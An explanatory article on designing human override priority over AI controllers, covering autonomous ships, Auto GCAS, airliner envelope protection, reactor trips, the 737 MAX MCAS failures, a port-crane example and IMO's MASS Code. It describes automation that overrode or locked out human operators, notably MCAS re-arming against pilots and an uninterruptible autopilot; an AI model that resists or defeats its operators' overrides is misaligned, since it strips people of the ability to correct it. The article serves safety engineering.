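# Human override priority in semi-autonomous systems: how operators keep top-level control over AI decisions

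## What it means to give a human priority over an AI controller

Human override priority is the design rule that a machine running partly on its own carries out a person's command when it conflicts with the software's. Engineers apply it to ships, aircraft, cars, drones, industrial plant, trading systems and, more recently, software agents that act on a user's behalf. The *AI controller* is the software that chooses and issues control actions, whether it uses fixed rules, as an ordinary autopilot does, or a learned model. The *operator* is the person who supervises or controls the system, on site or remotely. A system is *semi-autonomous* if its AI controller acts on its own for some functions or some of the time, but a human can still direct it or take over.

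The Japanese container ship Genbu is a system of this kind. It runs between Kobe and Tokyo and entered regular service with autonomous navigation on 30 January 2026, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2026). The foundation, which launched the programme behind the ship, rates its navigation as equivalent to Level 4 on the scale for automated cars, meaning it can run without human intervention in a designated area under certain conditions. Staff ashore watch Genbu and three other ships by satellite. When they transmit a new route, the ship changes course while under way, according to the Nippon.com article *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation*.

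### One override, from the screen to the rudder

Suppose a ship like Genbu is approaching a small fishing boat that its software has classified as a buoy. The sequence below combines descriptions of control from shore in several projects and papers, and may not match any single ship exactly.

At first the operator sees little information about the ship. In *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, Krogness describes shore screens that normally show only the most critical information, so that one crew can watch several vessels, and switch to a full view when a ship runs into difficulty. In this case no alarm sounds, because the software has not detected a problem. The operator happens to look at the camera picture and sees a boat. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) treats this as a separate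 scenario, in which only the operator detects the problem and must handle it manually.

The AI controller has meanwhile planned a slight turn, enough to clear a buoy but not a moving boat. The operator rejects the plan, claims the steering and orders a larger turn by satellite. The ship now has two commands for one rudder. *Arbitration* is the rule or mechanism that decides which command reaches the steering gear. If the operator has *control authority*, a system-enforced right to have one's commands carried out, the ship discards the AI controller's rudder order and passes on the operator's. *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025), a paper on certifying autonomous ships, requires that remote operators who judge that the controller is acting wrongly be able to disengage it and steer the ship themselves.

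The operator has now made an *override*, a human command that replaces or cancels what the AI controller is doing. If the operator then continues steering, the override is also a *takeover*. The transfer of control authority, in either direction, is a *handover*. Early experiments on automated inland vessels point to takeover times of more than 20 seconds, and the satellite link may fail before the takeover is complete. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) therefore combines the requirement that override be possible at all times with a *fallback state*, a predefined condition that the ship enters when it can no longer operate normally.

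### Advice, approval, veto and takeover

People use "human control" for at least four different acts. They are easiest to tell apart by what happens when the human does nothing.

| Act | If the human stays silent | Who controls the function afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Advice: the human supplies information or a preference | The AI controller carries on with its own plan | The AI controller |
| Approval: the human accepts or rejects a proposal | No action follows | The AI controller, within what the human accepted |
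| Veto: the human cancels an action | The action goes ahead | The AI controller, which needs another plan |
| Takeover: the human issues the commands | The AI controller stays in control | The human, until a handover |

Only veto and takeover are overrides, though advice can look like one. When the shore centre sends the ship Genbu a new route, the route is advice if the ship's own planning software can set it aside as unsafe, even if the operator's screen words it as an order.

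Approval and veto are also easy to mix up, since both may appear as a proposed manoeuvre with two buttons under it. If the operator looks away for a minute, the ship holds its old course under approval but makes the turn under veto. Neither is safer in general, because the old course may be the one that leads to the collision. A veto also only cancels a manoeuvre without replacing it, so an operator who cancels the slight turn still has a fishing boat ahead. Takeover lets the operator steer around the boat, but it requires the most from the operator, who must be fit to steer.

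The technical specification ISO/TS 23860 classifies control differently. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) explains that a shore centre can monitor, exercise strategic control (instructions to a whole fleet), exercise tactical control (influence on the automation's decisions) or control the ship directly. These modes describe how much the operator is involved in running the ship, but only direct control establishes whose command prevails in a conflict.

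### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the human's position relative to the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) gives definitions that carry over well to other fields.

With a human *in the loop*, the system takes no action until a human approves it. Hobbs and Li think this suits discrete decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. A shore operator is in the loop if they must confirm each change of route before the ship follows it.

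With a human *on the loop*, the AI controller acts independently, while the human receives status updates and can give it guidance. This suits cases where human decisions may come too slowly or approving every step would be pointless. The operator watching the ship steer around traffic is on the loop, and so is a driver supervising a car that keeps its own lane.

With a human *out of the loop*, the AI controller observes and acts alone, perhaps after some initial instructions. Hobbs and Li have in mind systems that cannot communicate regularly with an operator. A human can also be out of the loop because the system acts too fast for them to intervene. In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), John McDermid gives the example of stock exchanges, which automatically suspend trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. He argues that humans still have control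 there, but exercise it earlier, when they decide whether they trust the automatic shut-off enough to let the system run.

One machine can pass through all three arrangements in a day. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* describes an ore carrier that Polaris Shipping and the Korean firm Avikus are studying. Its bridge would be empty only on open-ocean stretches with light traffic, and Polaris intends to take crew response times into account when it sets the limits of unmanned operation.

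These labels reveal little about whether an operator has priority over the AI. Two operators on the loop may have the same screens, yet one can only send advice while the other can take the rudder at any moment.

### Authority, ability and responsibility

For a human to have real priority over an AI controller, the system must put the human's command first (authority), the human must be able to act well and in time (ability), and someone must answer for the result (responsibility). These terms come from research on cooperation between drivers and automated vehicles. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) extend them to AI systems in general in *Meaningful human control*, using automated cars and AI-based hiring as test cases.

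The crew of HMNZS Manawanui, a New Zealand navy survey ship, lacked effective authority over the autopilot when the ship ran onto a reef off Samoa in October 2024. It sank the next day. The crew had tried to turn the ship and then to stop it, but they had not disengaged the autopilot, and the ship kept going towards land. According to Schuler (2025), in *Loss of New Zealand Navy Ship Linked to Training Deficiencies, Autopilot Confusion*, they were using the thruster controls, which had no effect in that mode, and concluded that the thrusters had failed. According to the timeline in NZDF's *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024), they regained full control only when they disengaged the autopilot, ten minutes after the first grounding. The navy reasonably attributed the loss to human error, since standard procedure called for a check of the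 autopilot that nobody made, so the crew lacked ability as well as authority. But they also had a formal right to steer the ship that the controls did not enforce while the autopilot was engaged.

An operator can have full authority to override an automatic system and still be unable to use it. In October 2020, the skipper of the Norwegian fishing vessel Stian-Andre fell asleep while an automatic system steered along a preset route, and the vessel was lost. He was free to override the system at any time, but according to NSIA's *Report on the foundering of fishing vessel Stian-Andre outside Øksfjord* (2021), it required no action from him. The investigators judged that steering by hand on the approach to port would have helped keep him awake.

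A sleeping operator is the extreme case of someone unable to override an AI controller. McDermid, in the University of York piece, says the human needs enough time to understand what the system is about to do, enough knowledge to judge it, and enough practised skill to carry out the alternative. He adds that the knowledge should come from somewhere other than the system itself, a condition designers could easily overlook. An operator who learns everything from the AI controller has no grounds for disagreeing with it and will tend to click "OK". Attention is also a problem. MarineLink's *Time to Rethink Watchkeeping* (2026) reports the view of the UK's marine accident investigators that humans are poor monitors and find other things to do when under-stimulated.

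Responsibility is harder to illustrate, because after an accident there is nearly always somebody to blame. The 2015 grounding of the Norwegian ferry Godfjord comes close to a case where nobody was responsible. The captain, believing he had switched on the autopilot, turned to paperwork on the chart table. The lookout had not come up to the bridge. AIBN's *Report on marine accident* (2017) established that nobody was navigating or steering for the last few minutes. The captain was still in command, but during those minutes no human treated the steering as his own task, and no machine was doing it.

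This kind of gap can occur in more places when a ship is controlled from shore. In *The MASS Code*, an opinion piece on the voluntary international code for autonomous ships, Ramidi points out that the master, the remote operator, the automation provider, the software integrator and the communications supplier may all influence an outcome. He expects investigations to turn into disputes over system boundaries and contract wording unless someone allocates authority among these parties beforehand.

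How should the three conditions relate to one another? Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt an ordering from the vehicle research:

$$\text{responsibility} \le \text{authority} \le \text{ability}$$

People should answer only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. This rule protects operators from becoming scapegoats. It also explains why a formal last word gives a person little control by itself. A manager who has final say over hiring but merely signs off the software's recommendations has more authority than ability. The rule does not guarantee that the human has priority, since a passenger with no controls and no duties satisfies it. Priority also requires that the human's authority outrank the AI controller's wherever their commands conflict.

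### Why put a human on top, and why set limits

The usual case for human priority starts from situations that the designers did not foresee. Engineers specify an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which the automation should work, but real conditions can fall outside it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that nobody can predict precisely how a learning system will behave in an open environment. Sensing is a related worry, since a controller can follow its rules correctly and still steer into a boat that it has classified as a buoy. A human helps here only if they have another view of the scene, which is McDermid's point about independent knowledge. The case also rests on accountability. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard responsibility as something only humans can bear, so a human who will answer for the outcome needs the means to change it.

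The case for limits rests on human error and human slowness. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, dispute the maxim that the human must always have final authority, and they do it with a small probability model. A car ahead brakes hard and the driver does not react. The computer can either warn the driver or apply the brakes itself. Automatic braking prevents the accident if the computer correctly detects both the danger and the driver's inaction. If the two detections fail independently of each other, this gives

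$$P_{\text{brake}} = P(\text{detects danger}) \times P(\text{detects inaction})$$

A warning works only if, in addition, the driver acts on it:

$$P_{\text{warn}} = P_{\text{brake}} \times P(\text{driver responds to warning})$$

The last factor, the probability that the driver responds, cannot exceed 1, so warning is never more likely than braking to prevent this accident. With invented probabilities of 0.95 for each detection and 0.8 for the driver's response, braking succeeds about 90% of the time and warning about 72%.

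The model also shows a drawback to the extra safety. False alarms are equally likely under both designs, but a false warning annoys the driver, while false braking may get the car hit from behind. Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that temporarily transferring authority to the machine may be indispensable for safety, which is a much weaker claim than that the machine should outrank the driver. For unsafe lane changes, they distinguish *hard protection*, where the car temporarily ignores the driver's steering, from *soft protection*, where the wheel stiffens but the driver can still turn it. Soft protection leaves the driver with final authority and makes it harder to override the car by mistake.

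Auto GCAS, a system on the F-16 fighter, can overrule the pilot. If the pilot is about to fly into the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots since 2014. It contains no machine learning, and it acts only after the point when a human pilot would already have manoeuvred. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third.

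## Deciding which of the AI's decisions a human may override

The designer has to decide whether the human or the computer has priority separately for each function, meaning each job that the AI controller does, such as holding a heading or braking for an obstacle. A single rule for the whole machine is too coarse. An F-16 pilot, for example, has priority over the aircraft's software in almost everything, but the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) has priority over the pilot in the last moments before a crash.

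For each function, the designer needs to answer three questions:

1. What harm follows if the AI controller is wrong and nobody can override it?
2. What harm follows if the human is wrong and overrides it?
3. How many seconds are there to decide?

A little arithmetic connects the first two. Suppose the operator and the AI controller disagree and exactly one of them is right. Let $p$ be the probability that it is the AI controller, $H_{\text{AI}}$ the harm from obeying a wrong AI controller, and $H_{\text{human}}$ the harm from obeying a wrong human. Giving the AI controller priority does less expected harm if

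$$(1-p)\,H_{\text{AI}} < p\,H_{\text{human}}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{H_{\text{AI}}}{H_{\text{AI}}+H_{\text{human}}}$$

If the AI controller's mistakes and the human's are equally harmful, priority should go to whichever party is right more often when they disagree. If the AI's mistakes are nine times as harmful, it should have priority only if it is right in more than 90% of disagreements.

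Readers can easily overestimate $p$ by mistaking it for the AI controller's general accuracy. For example, suppose a protective function guards against a danger that arises once in a million trips, and its sensor raises a false alarm once in 100,000 trips. The function behaves correctly on 99.999% of trips. But in a million trips it will respond to one real danger and ten false alarms, so an operator who resisted every activation would be right ten times out of eleven.

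The third question, how much time there is to act, determines whether an override is worth having. In air traffic management, planners can balance flights and controllers' workloads up to seven days ahead. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, note that this leaves people ample time to review automated recommendations, so requiring human approval has little downside. If there were only two seconds to act, requiring approval would amount to doing nothing. A later section covers how quickly operators actually react, but the designer needs at least a rough figure at this stage.

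### Hard and soft limits in airliners

Airbus and Boeing have different ways of keeping an aircraft within its *flight envelope*, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it flies safely. On a modern Airbus, the sidestick sends the pilot's inputs to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal mode, the computers keep the aircraft's bank, pitch and load within set limits, however far the pilot moves the stick. This is an example of what Inagaki and Sheridan call hard protection.

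Boeing's traditional approach is closer to soft protection. On the Boeing 777, for example, the controls become heavier as the pilot pushes past a limit, but the pilot can still carry out the manoeuvre by using enough force.

Hard limits protect a frightened pilot who sees a mountain ahead and might otherwise pull back too hard and stall the aircraft. The pilot can pull all the way back and get the steepest safe climb without having to judge it. The argument for soft limits is that the pilot may one day need more than the designers allowed, and that an overstressed wing is better than a collision. The choice depends on how often pilots need to exceed the limit, compared with how often they exceed it by mistake.

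Hard limits also depend on good data. If an Airbus's computers detect that they have lost data they need, the aircraft drops into modes with fewer protections, which gives the pilot more authority. This is sensible, but it only helps if the computers detect that the data are bad.

### A fighter that briefly locks out its pilot

The engineers behind Auto GCAS at first gave the pilot a full override because pilots insisted on having final authority, but flight tests changed their minds. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a journalist's account of flying in the test aircraft, reports that American and Swedish teams flew more than 350 test manoeuvres in 1998, including dives at the ground and at mountainsides. In the hardest recoveries, a pilot input in the wrong direction for 0.3 seconds made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet more altitude.

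The team then locked the pilot out of roll and yaw during a recovery. The pilot can still pull the nose up harder, and can cancel the whole manoeuvre by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force. The system therefore ignores accidental nudges but still responds to deliberate commands. Designers can resolve much of the dispute over final authority by separating these two kinds of input.

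The software also limits how long it holds priority. It continuously simulates the aircraft's best possible recovery and calculates how much time remains before the aircraft would sink below a minimum altitude chosen by the pilot. Two arrowheads normally appear in the pilot's display five seconds before the system acts. If the pilot does nothing, the arrowheads meet and the recovery begins, with a roll of up to 180 degrees per second and a pull-up at about five times the force of gravity. Once the flight path clears the terrain, the system returns control to the pilot and announces "You got it!"

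An unnecessary recovery would throw the pilot around the cockpit and spoil the mission, but a missed one would usually kill the pilot, who may be unconscious or may not know which way is up. Because a missed recovery is so much worse and there is so little time, the software can justifiably act before the pilot does.

### A reactor trip that nobody stops halfway

Nuclear engineers have gone further and made some protective actions impossible to interrupt. One protective action is the *reactor trip*, which quickly shuts down the chain reaction. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires that the protection system start such actions automatically and that operators also be able to start them manually. The NRC's *Appendix 7.1-B Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std 279* (2015) tells reviewers to look for "seal-in" features, which hold a protective action in place until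 it is complete. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Regulatory Guide 1.62 Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* applies the same principle to actions started by a person.

This gives priority to the action, whether the operator or the automatic system started it. The operator can trip the reactor when the automatic system has not, but cannot stop a trip midway even if a reading has returned to normal. Any doubts about a trip must be resolved before it begins, so the NRC guidance allows a time delay where the safety function permits one. It also lets the system confirm that a command is valid before the seal-in takes effect, provided the system still responds fast enough.

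Events at the Salem plant in New Jersey showed the value of the operator's right to start a trip. On 22 and 25 February 1983, both of Unit 1's trip breakers failed to open on an automatic signal, and operators tripped the reactor by hand each time. According to the NRC's *Issue 75*, poor maintenance had left relays in the breakers badly worn. If the designers had given the automatic system sole control of the trip, the operators could not have stepped in when it failed.

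This one-way rule suits machines that have a safe state to go to. Under the NRC guidance, trip functions should fail in the tripped state, because an unnecessary shutdown mostly just loses electricity production. Other safety equipment often has to stay in its current state when it fails. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of a reactor shutdown, so a designer cannot apply the reactor rule unchanged to an autopilot.

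### The autopilot that would not give control back

In 2006, Boeing patented a design for an *uninterruptible autopilot* for use against hijackers. Pilots, onboard sensors or a government agency using a radio or satellite link could have activated it. The aircraft would then have flown itself to a designated airstrip and landed, and no one on board could have regained control.

The autopilot would prevent a hijacker from overriding it, but it would also lock out the crew, possibly for hours, because it cannot detect who is at the controls. A false activation would therefore leave the pilots unable to fly the aircraft. An attacker who broke into the remote link could also seize the aircraft, and the crew could not resist. Safety concerns, including the risk of hacking, have kept the system out of service, and there is no public evidence that anyone has installed it in an airliner.

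Auto GCAS and the uninterruptible autopilot both overrule pilots, but Auto GCAS does so for only one manoeuvre, which the pilot can deliberately cancel. The uninterruptible autopilot would control every function until landing, which is close to the worst possible answer to the first question.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing did not intend the 737 MAX's software to take priority over its pilots, who in principle had two ways to override it. In two accidents, the pilots still could not counter it, and 346 people died.

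The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. According to the FAA (2020), the American aviation regulator, these engines make the control column feel lighter than the rules allow in some unusual conditions, such as an approaching stall. Boeing addressed this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, exceeded a certain value. MCAS then moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, so the pilot had to pull harder, as the rules required.

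MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees per activation, so a full activation took about nine seconds. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but data from just one was enough to activate MCAS.

#### Why it kept firing

Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. The captain's sensor read more than 20 degrees higher than the copilot's, according to Fortune (2018). MCAS responded to the false high reading by pushing the nose down.

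A pilot could stop this at once with the electric trim switch on the control wheel, which moves the stabiliser back. But releasing the switch reset the software, and if the sensor still read high five seconds later, MCAS commanded the nose down again. Each command moved the stabiliser further from its current position, regardless of how far it had already travelled.

The pilots' override therefore re-armed the function they were trying to counteract. Suppose a pilot reverses 1.5 degrees (an invented figure) of each 2.5-degree command. Each round leaves the stabiliser one degree further nose-down, which adds up to four degrees after four rounds. The FAA found that repeated commands could move the stabiliser so far that the crew could no longer hold the nose up with the control column.

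#### What the crews could do

The lasting remedy was a pair of cutout switches between the pilots, which disabled MCAS by stopping the stabiliser motor. On the same aircraft's previous flight, the crew had faced a similar fault, followed the runaway stabiliser checklist, used the switches and reached their destination. The FAA concluded from that flight that an average crew with no knowledge of MCAS could diagnose and handle the failure.

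One successful flight was weak evidence for such a general conclusion. On the accident flight, the false sensor data also triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and a warning light for the control-feel system. Bellamy (2019) quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that these messages and the activation of MCAS affected the crew's understanding of the situation. The investigators also faulted Boeing for assuming that a crew would respond correctly within three seconds, although the crew did not know the system existed. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) adds that Boeing's simulator tests never covered repeated activations.

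Lion Air Flight 610 hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, according to the ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, and all 189 people on board died. The Indonesian report listed nine contributing factors. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) identifies reliance on a single sensor as one of them and places Boeing at the start of the chain of causes, but stresses that the crash would not have happened without the other factors.

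Nine days after the accident, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The agency meant this as an interim measure and told Boeing to work on the software. Until that work was finished, MCAS could still activate repeatedly because of one faulty sensor, and safety depended on the pilots overriding it.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, while this was still the case. The left sensor malfunctioned 10 seconds after the nose lifted at take-off. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that the engines stayed at take-off thrust and that the crew found it harder, and eventually impossible, to counter MCAS with either the control columns or the electric trim. All 157 people on board died.

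Investigators still disagree about the crew's part in the second accident. In their final report, Ethiopian investigators blamed Boeing alone and concluded that MCAS had put the aircraft into an unrecoverable dive, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) held that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures then in place, and French investigators also criticised the report. The NTSB noted that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every operator four months before the crash. But regulators had required only written instructions for pilots, not formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

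The American criticism changes little for a designer, even though it may well be right about what a well-prepared crew could have done. One failed sensor still left everyone on board dependent on two people finding the right response in time while dealing with several other warnings.

#### How the redesign limited MCAS

Boeing kept MCAS, because the aircraft would not meet the handling rules without it or something comparable. According to the FAA, the new software differs in these ways:

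- MCAS compares both sensors and does not act on them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high. Using the trim switch pauses that action but no longer resets it.
- It stops before the stabiliser reaches a position that the pilots could not counter with the control column alone.
- A separate monitor compares the flight control computers and shuts down erroneous stabiliser commands.

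Boeing also made the warning for disagreement between the two sensors standard on every 737 MAX. Previously, it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* remarks on how little Boeing had to change to make a false activation harmless.

The pilots' formal authority hardly changed, since they already had trim and cutout switches before the accidents. The redesign mainly reduced the harm that MCAS can do when it is wrong, so that an override no longer has to be quick. The FAA required that, after any foreseeable stabiliser failure, safe flight must not depend on how promptly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. A designer who answers the first question with "a crash, unless the operator reacts" should change the function before deciding whether the operator or the system has priority.

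### Should automation ever outrank the human?

The best evidence that an automated system should sometimes act without the pilot comes from the years when fighters could only warn of a ground collision. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that these warnings did not change the accident rate per flight hour. They were useless to an unconscious pilot, and they often came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off. The designers of Auto GCAS concluded that a successful system had to avoid nuisance activations and be able to fly the recovery itself.

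Hobbs and Li's count of pilots saved by Auto GCAS may overstate the system's benefit, because some pilots might have pulled up unaided a moment later and the count leaves out any harm from unnecessary recoveries. The benefit is clearer in the case of one foreign trainee, who lost consciousness under high g-forces and survived after Auto GCAS recovered his F-16. A rule that always gave the human final authority would not have helped him, because he was unconscious and could not use it.

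But software that can save a pilot from a mistake can also force a mistake on a pilot who is right, as happened on the 737 MAX. Boeing built MCAS for high angles of attack outside normal operation, so a persistent high reading during an ordinary climb was probably more likely to come from a broken sensor than from a real approach to a stall. This is the false-alarm problem from the start of the section. Every copy of the software also has the same faults, such as the reset logic on every 737 MAX, while different crews may make different mistakes.

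Supporters of automation can fairly answer that the crashes do not discredit the principle, because MCAS was badly designed. Auto GCAS uses satellite and inertial navigation, a terrain database and a radar altimeter, and it returns control to the pilot with the aircraft climbing. MCAS relied on one sensor and left the aircraft further out of trim each time it activated. But Boeing's engineers presumably did not think MCAS was dangerous, so designers' confidence is a poor reason to remove an override. Tests that include failed sensors and repeated activations are a better reason.

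The evidence supports letting automation override people only when waiting would cause severe, imminent harm and they could recover from a false activation. The automation should return control when the danger ends. People should also be able to cancel its action deliberately unless completing it puts the machine in a safe state, as a reactor trip does. Auto GCAS meets these conditions, but the original MCAS did not, and the uninterruptible autopilot fails them by design.

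### A worked example: the port crane

This example uses an imaginary crane that runs on rails along a quay and loads containers onto trucks. An AI controller does most of this work while an operator watches by camera from an office. All the figures below are invented. They express harm in money, counting a death as €5 million, only so that the two kinds of mistake can be compared. The fifth column applies the formula from the start of the section.

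| Function | Harm if the AI is wrong and nobody can override it | Harm if the human is wrong and overrides it | Time to decide | AI deserves priority if right in more than | Order of priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when a sensor detects a person on the rails | €2,000 (ten-minute delay) | €5 million (a death) | 2 s | 0.04% of disagreements | AI's stop, then operator. The operator can restart the crane only after it has come to rest |
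| Refuse to lift an overweight container | €5,000 (delayed lift) | €8 million (the crane collapses) | 1 s | 0.06% | AI's limit, then operator. The operator can always lower the load |
| Park and lock the crane in high wind | €20,000 (lost working time) | €10 million (the wind drives the crane along the quay) | 120 s | 0.2% | Either can start parking. The operator can cancel only if a second wind gauge reads below the limit |
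| Lower a container onto a truck | €5 million (it crushes an occupied cab) | €50,000 (an unnecessary stop damages cargo) | 8 s | 99% | Operator's stop, then AI |
| Choose the next container | €3,000 (extra moves) | €3,000 (extra moves) | 600 s | 50% | Operator, then AI if the operator is silent |

The fourth row applies only if the operator can stop the lowering but not take it over. If the operator can also lower the container by hand, a human mistake may crush the cab too. Both harms are then €5 million, so the threshold falls from 99% to 50%. The designer might reasonably let the operator stop the lowering at any time but allow a takeover only after the container has come to rest.

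On the figures in the first row, the crane could stop falsely almost 2,500 times for every person it saved, and automatic stopping would still be worthwhile. In practice, the staff would look for a way to disable the sensor long before that, as pilots did with their early warnings. The designer therefore also needs a limit on false stops, which the formula does not supply.

The functions can also conflict with one another. In a rising wind, the crane may have to travel to its parking place while somebody is standing on the rails. The designer has to rank the rows too, and a reasonable order for this crane would be:

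1. a stop ordered by the operator or triggered by a person on the rails
2. the weight limit on lifting
3. parking in high wind
4. the operator's other commands
5. the AI controller's own plan

With this order, the crane waits for the person to move, even in high wind. If waiting could leave the crane exposed for too long, the designer should add brakes that can clamp it to the rails wherever it stands.

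## Naming one responsible human for each node

The port crane's order of priority puts "the operator" above the AI controller but does not identify that person. The operator's identity is obvious when one person monitors one crane, but with twelve cranes, three shifts and a supervisor who sometimes helps out, two people may each assume that the other is watching crane seven.

A company can prevent this by dividing its system into *nodes* and naming one *responsible human* for each. A node is a separately controlled unit, such as a ship, a vehicle, an airspace sector or a software agent. The responsible human is the person who is accountable for the node at a given moment and has the means to intervene in it. A job title is not enough, because several people on duty may hold the same one.

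The person responsible for a node needs to know what it is doing, be trained to take it over, have authority that the system enforces, and have a working control. The captain of the ferry Godfjord met the last three requirements but did not know that nothing was steering his ship.

### One master per ship

Shipping has unusually explicit rules on this. In 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* as resolution MSC.595(111). The Code covers cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions and the shore centres that run them. IMO invited governments to apply it from 1 July 2026. The Code is voluntary, so its provisions use "should" rather than "must", but IMO drafted it so that it could later become binding.

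Its central rules concern the master, the person in command of the ship:

- A human master is responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times, whatever the mode of operation, and should have the means to intervene.
- Only one master should be responsible at any moment, although several may take turns during a voyage.
- The master may work on board or at a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anybody else is.
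- Before a new master takes over at a centre, there should be enough time and suitable procedures for that person to understand the situation and become familiar with the ship.

The master therefore remains responsible while the software steers. IMO's Code defines an "agent" as any human or program that performs or supervises control actions, so software may supervise other software, but a program cannot be the master.

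The IMO defines an override as taking over control of functions that are under autonomous or remote operation. Under this definition, which differs from everyday usage, a sailor on board who takes over the steering from a colleague ashore performs an override, even though no AI controller is involved. Cancelling a single manoeuvre does not count, because the human has not taken over control.

#### What the master and the operators need

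All crew and remote operators who manage the ship's operation should be able to interpret what the system reports, supervise it, check its decisions where appropriate, and intervene. IMO wants them to have "ample time and sufficient information" to do so, and always to be able and prepared to take over an autonomous function "without risk to the outcome of the task". This standard is demanding, given how slow takeovers were in the early experiments on inland vessels. A company can probably meet it only if the ship stays safe by itself until the human is ready to take over.

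Remote operators should meet at least the requirements of the international convention on seafarers' training and have further training in remote operation. They also need to learn the particular ship before they work on it. Alerts should reach the master at all times. The navigation system should not use a voyage plan, or a change to one, until the master has checked and approved it.

According to the IMO, an override should be simple to operate, independent of the system it controls, and able to give the human control immediately. It should work from every place where someone can control the ship's navigation. Simpler override controls might have kept HMNZS Manawanui off the reef. Independence matters because an override command that runs through the navigation software may freeze if that software does.

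#### Moving control from one place to another

When control moves between desks, centres or the ship itself, IMO expects the following:

- All the necessary information can move with it.
- The transfer also works during a failure or an emergency.
- Two locations can never exercise control at the same time.
- Both the centre and the ship clearly show which location has control.
- The ship is never without control during the transfer.

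These rules cover where control is, while the rule on masters covers who is responsible. A remote operator may be steering from one desk while the master sits at another. This separation is normal on a ship's bridge too, where the master rarely holds the wheel. It becomes dangerous if the master cannot reach the person steering or believes that somebody else is in command.

### How many ships one master may hold

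The Code allows only one master per ship at a time but does not limit how many ships one master may have. IMO expects some centres to run several ships and asks for a separate minimum crewing document for each, plus an overall watchkeeping plan approved by every national authority involved. If a centre approved for one ship adds a second, the authority may need to review the assumptions behind that approval. Each authority therefore judges how many ships per master are acceptable.

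Other provisions limit it indirectly. Because the master should be on board if anyone else is, no master can command two ships with people on them at once, and a master ashore can command only ships with no one on board. Taken literally, this rule would require the master to be on board even when a repair technician visits. It would also require a master on board a crewless ship that rescued people from the sea, although another part of the Code provides for rescued people to communicate with the centre ashore. IMO probably did not intend either result.

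Emergencies also limit how many ships one master can oversee. When an emergency alarm sounds, designated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency ends. A master with four ships can do that for one, but someone else must then look after the other three. IMO suggests that desks be able to pass a ship's alerts to another desk, and that an abnormal situation affecting more than one ship count as an alarm. But a storm or a failed satellite link could affect all four ships at once, so the limit depends on how quickly the master can deal with each ship and who can help.

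### An airspace sector with a digital controller

In Europe, two air traffic controllers usually manage each sector of airspace together. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) is developing a system that would let one controller manage a sector with an AI partner, the Digital Interactive Reliable Controller (DIRC).

*Cost-Effectiveness of the "Digital Air Traffic Controller"* (Engel, Jung and Wozny, 2025) describes a prototype for upper airspace. The prototype can guide a flight through the sector, judge whether the traffic is becoming too complex for it, find and resolve conflicts between aircraft, and alert the human to urgent events. It does not need the human's approval for every action.

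DLR assigns whole flights to either DIRC or the human, rather than splitting the work by task, such as having DIRC look for conflicts while the human talks to pilots. *Synergies in the Skies* (2025), a paper from DLR's Institute of Flight Guidance, explains that people perform poorly when they only watch an automated system. If DIRC handled all conflicts, the human would lose track of them and might need too long to catch up when DIRC failed. A human with their own flights has to keep assessing the traffic. For the same reason, the paper advises against giving DIRC too many flights, even if it could handle more.

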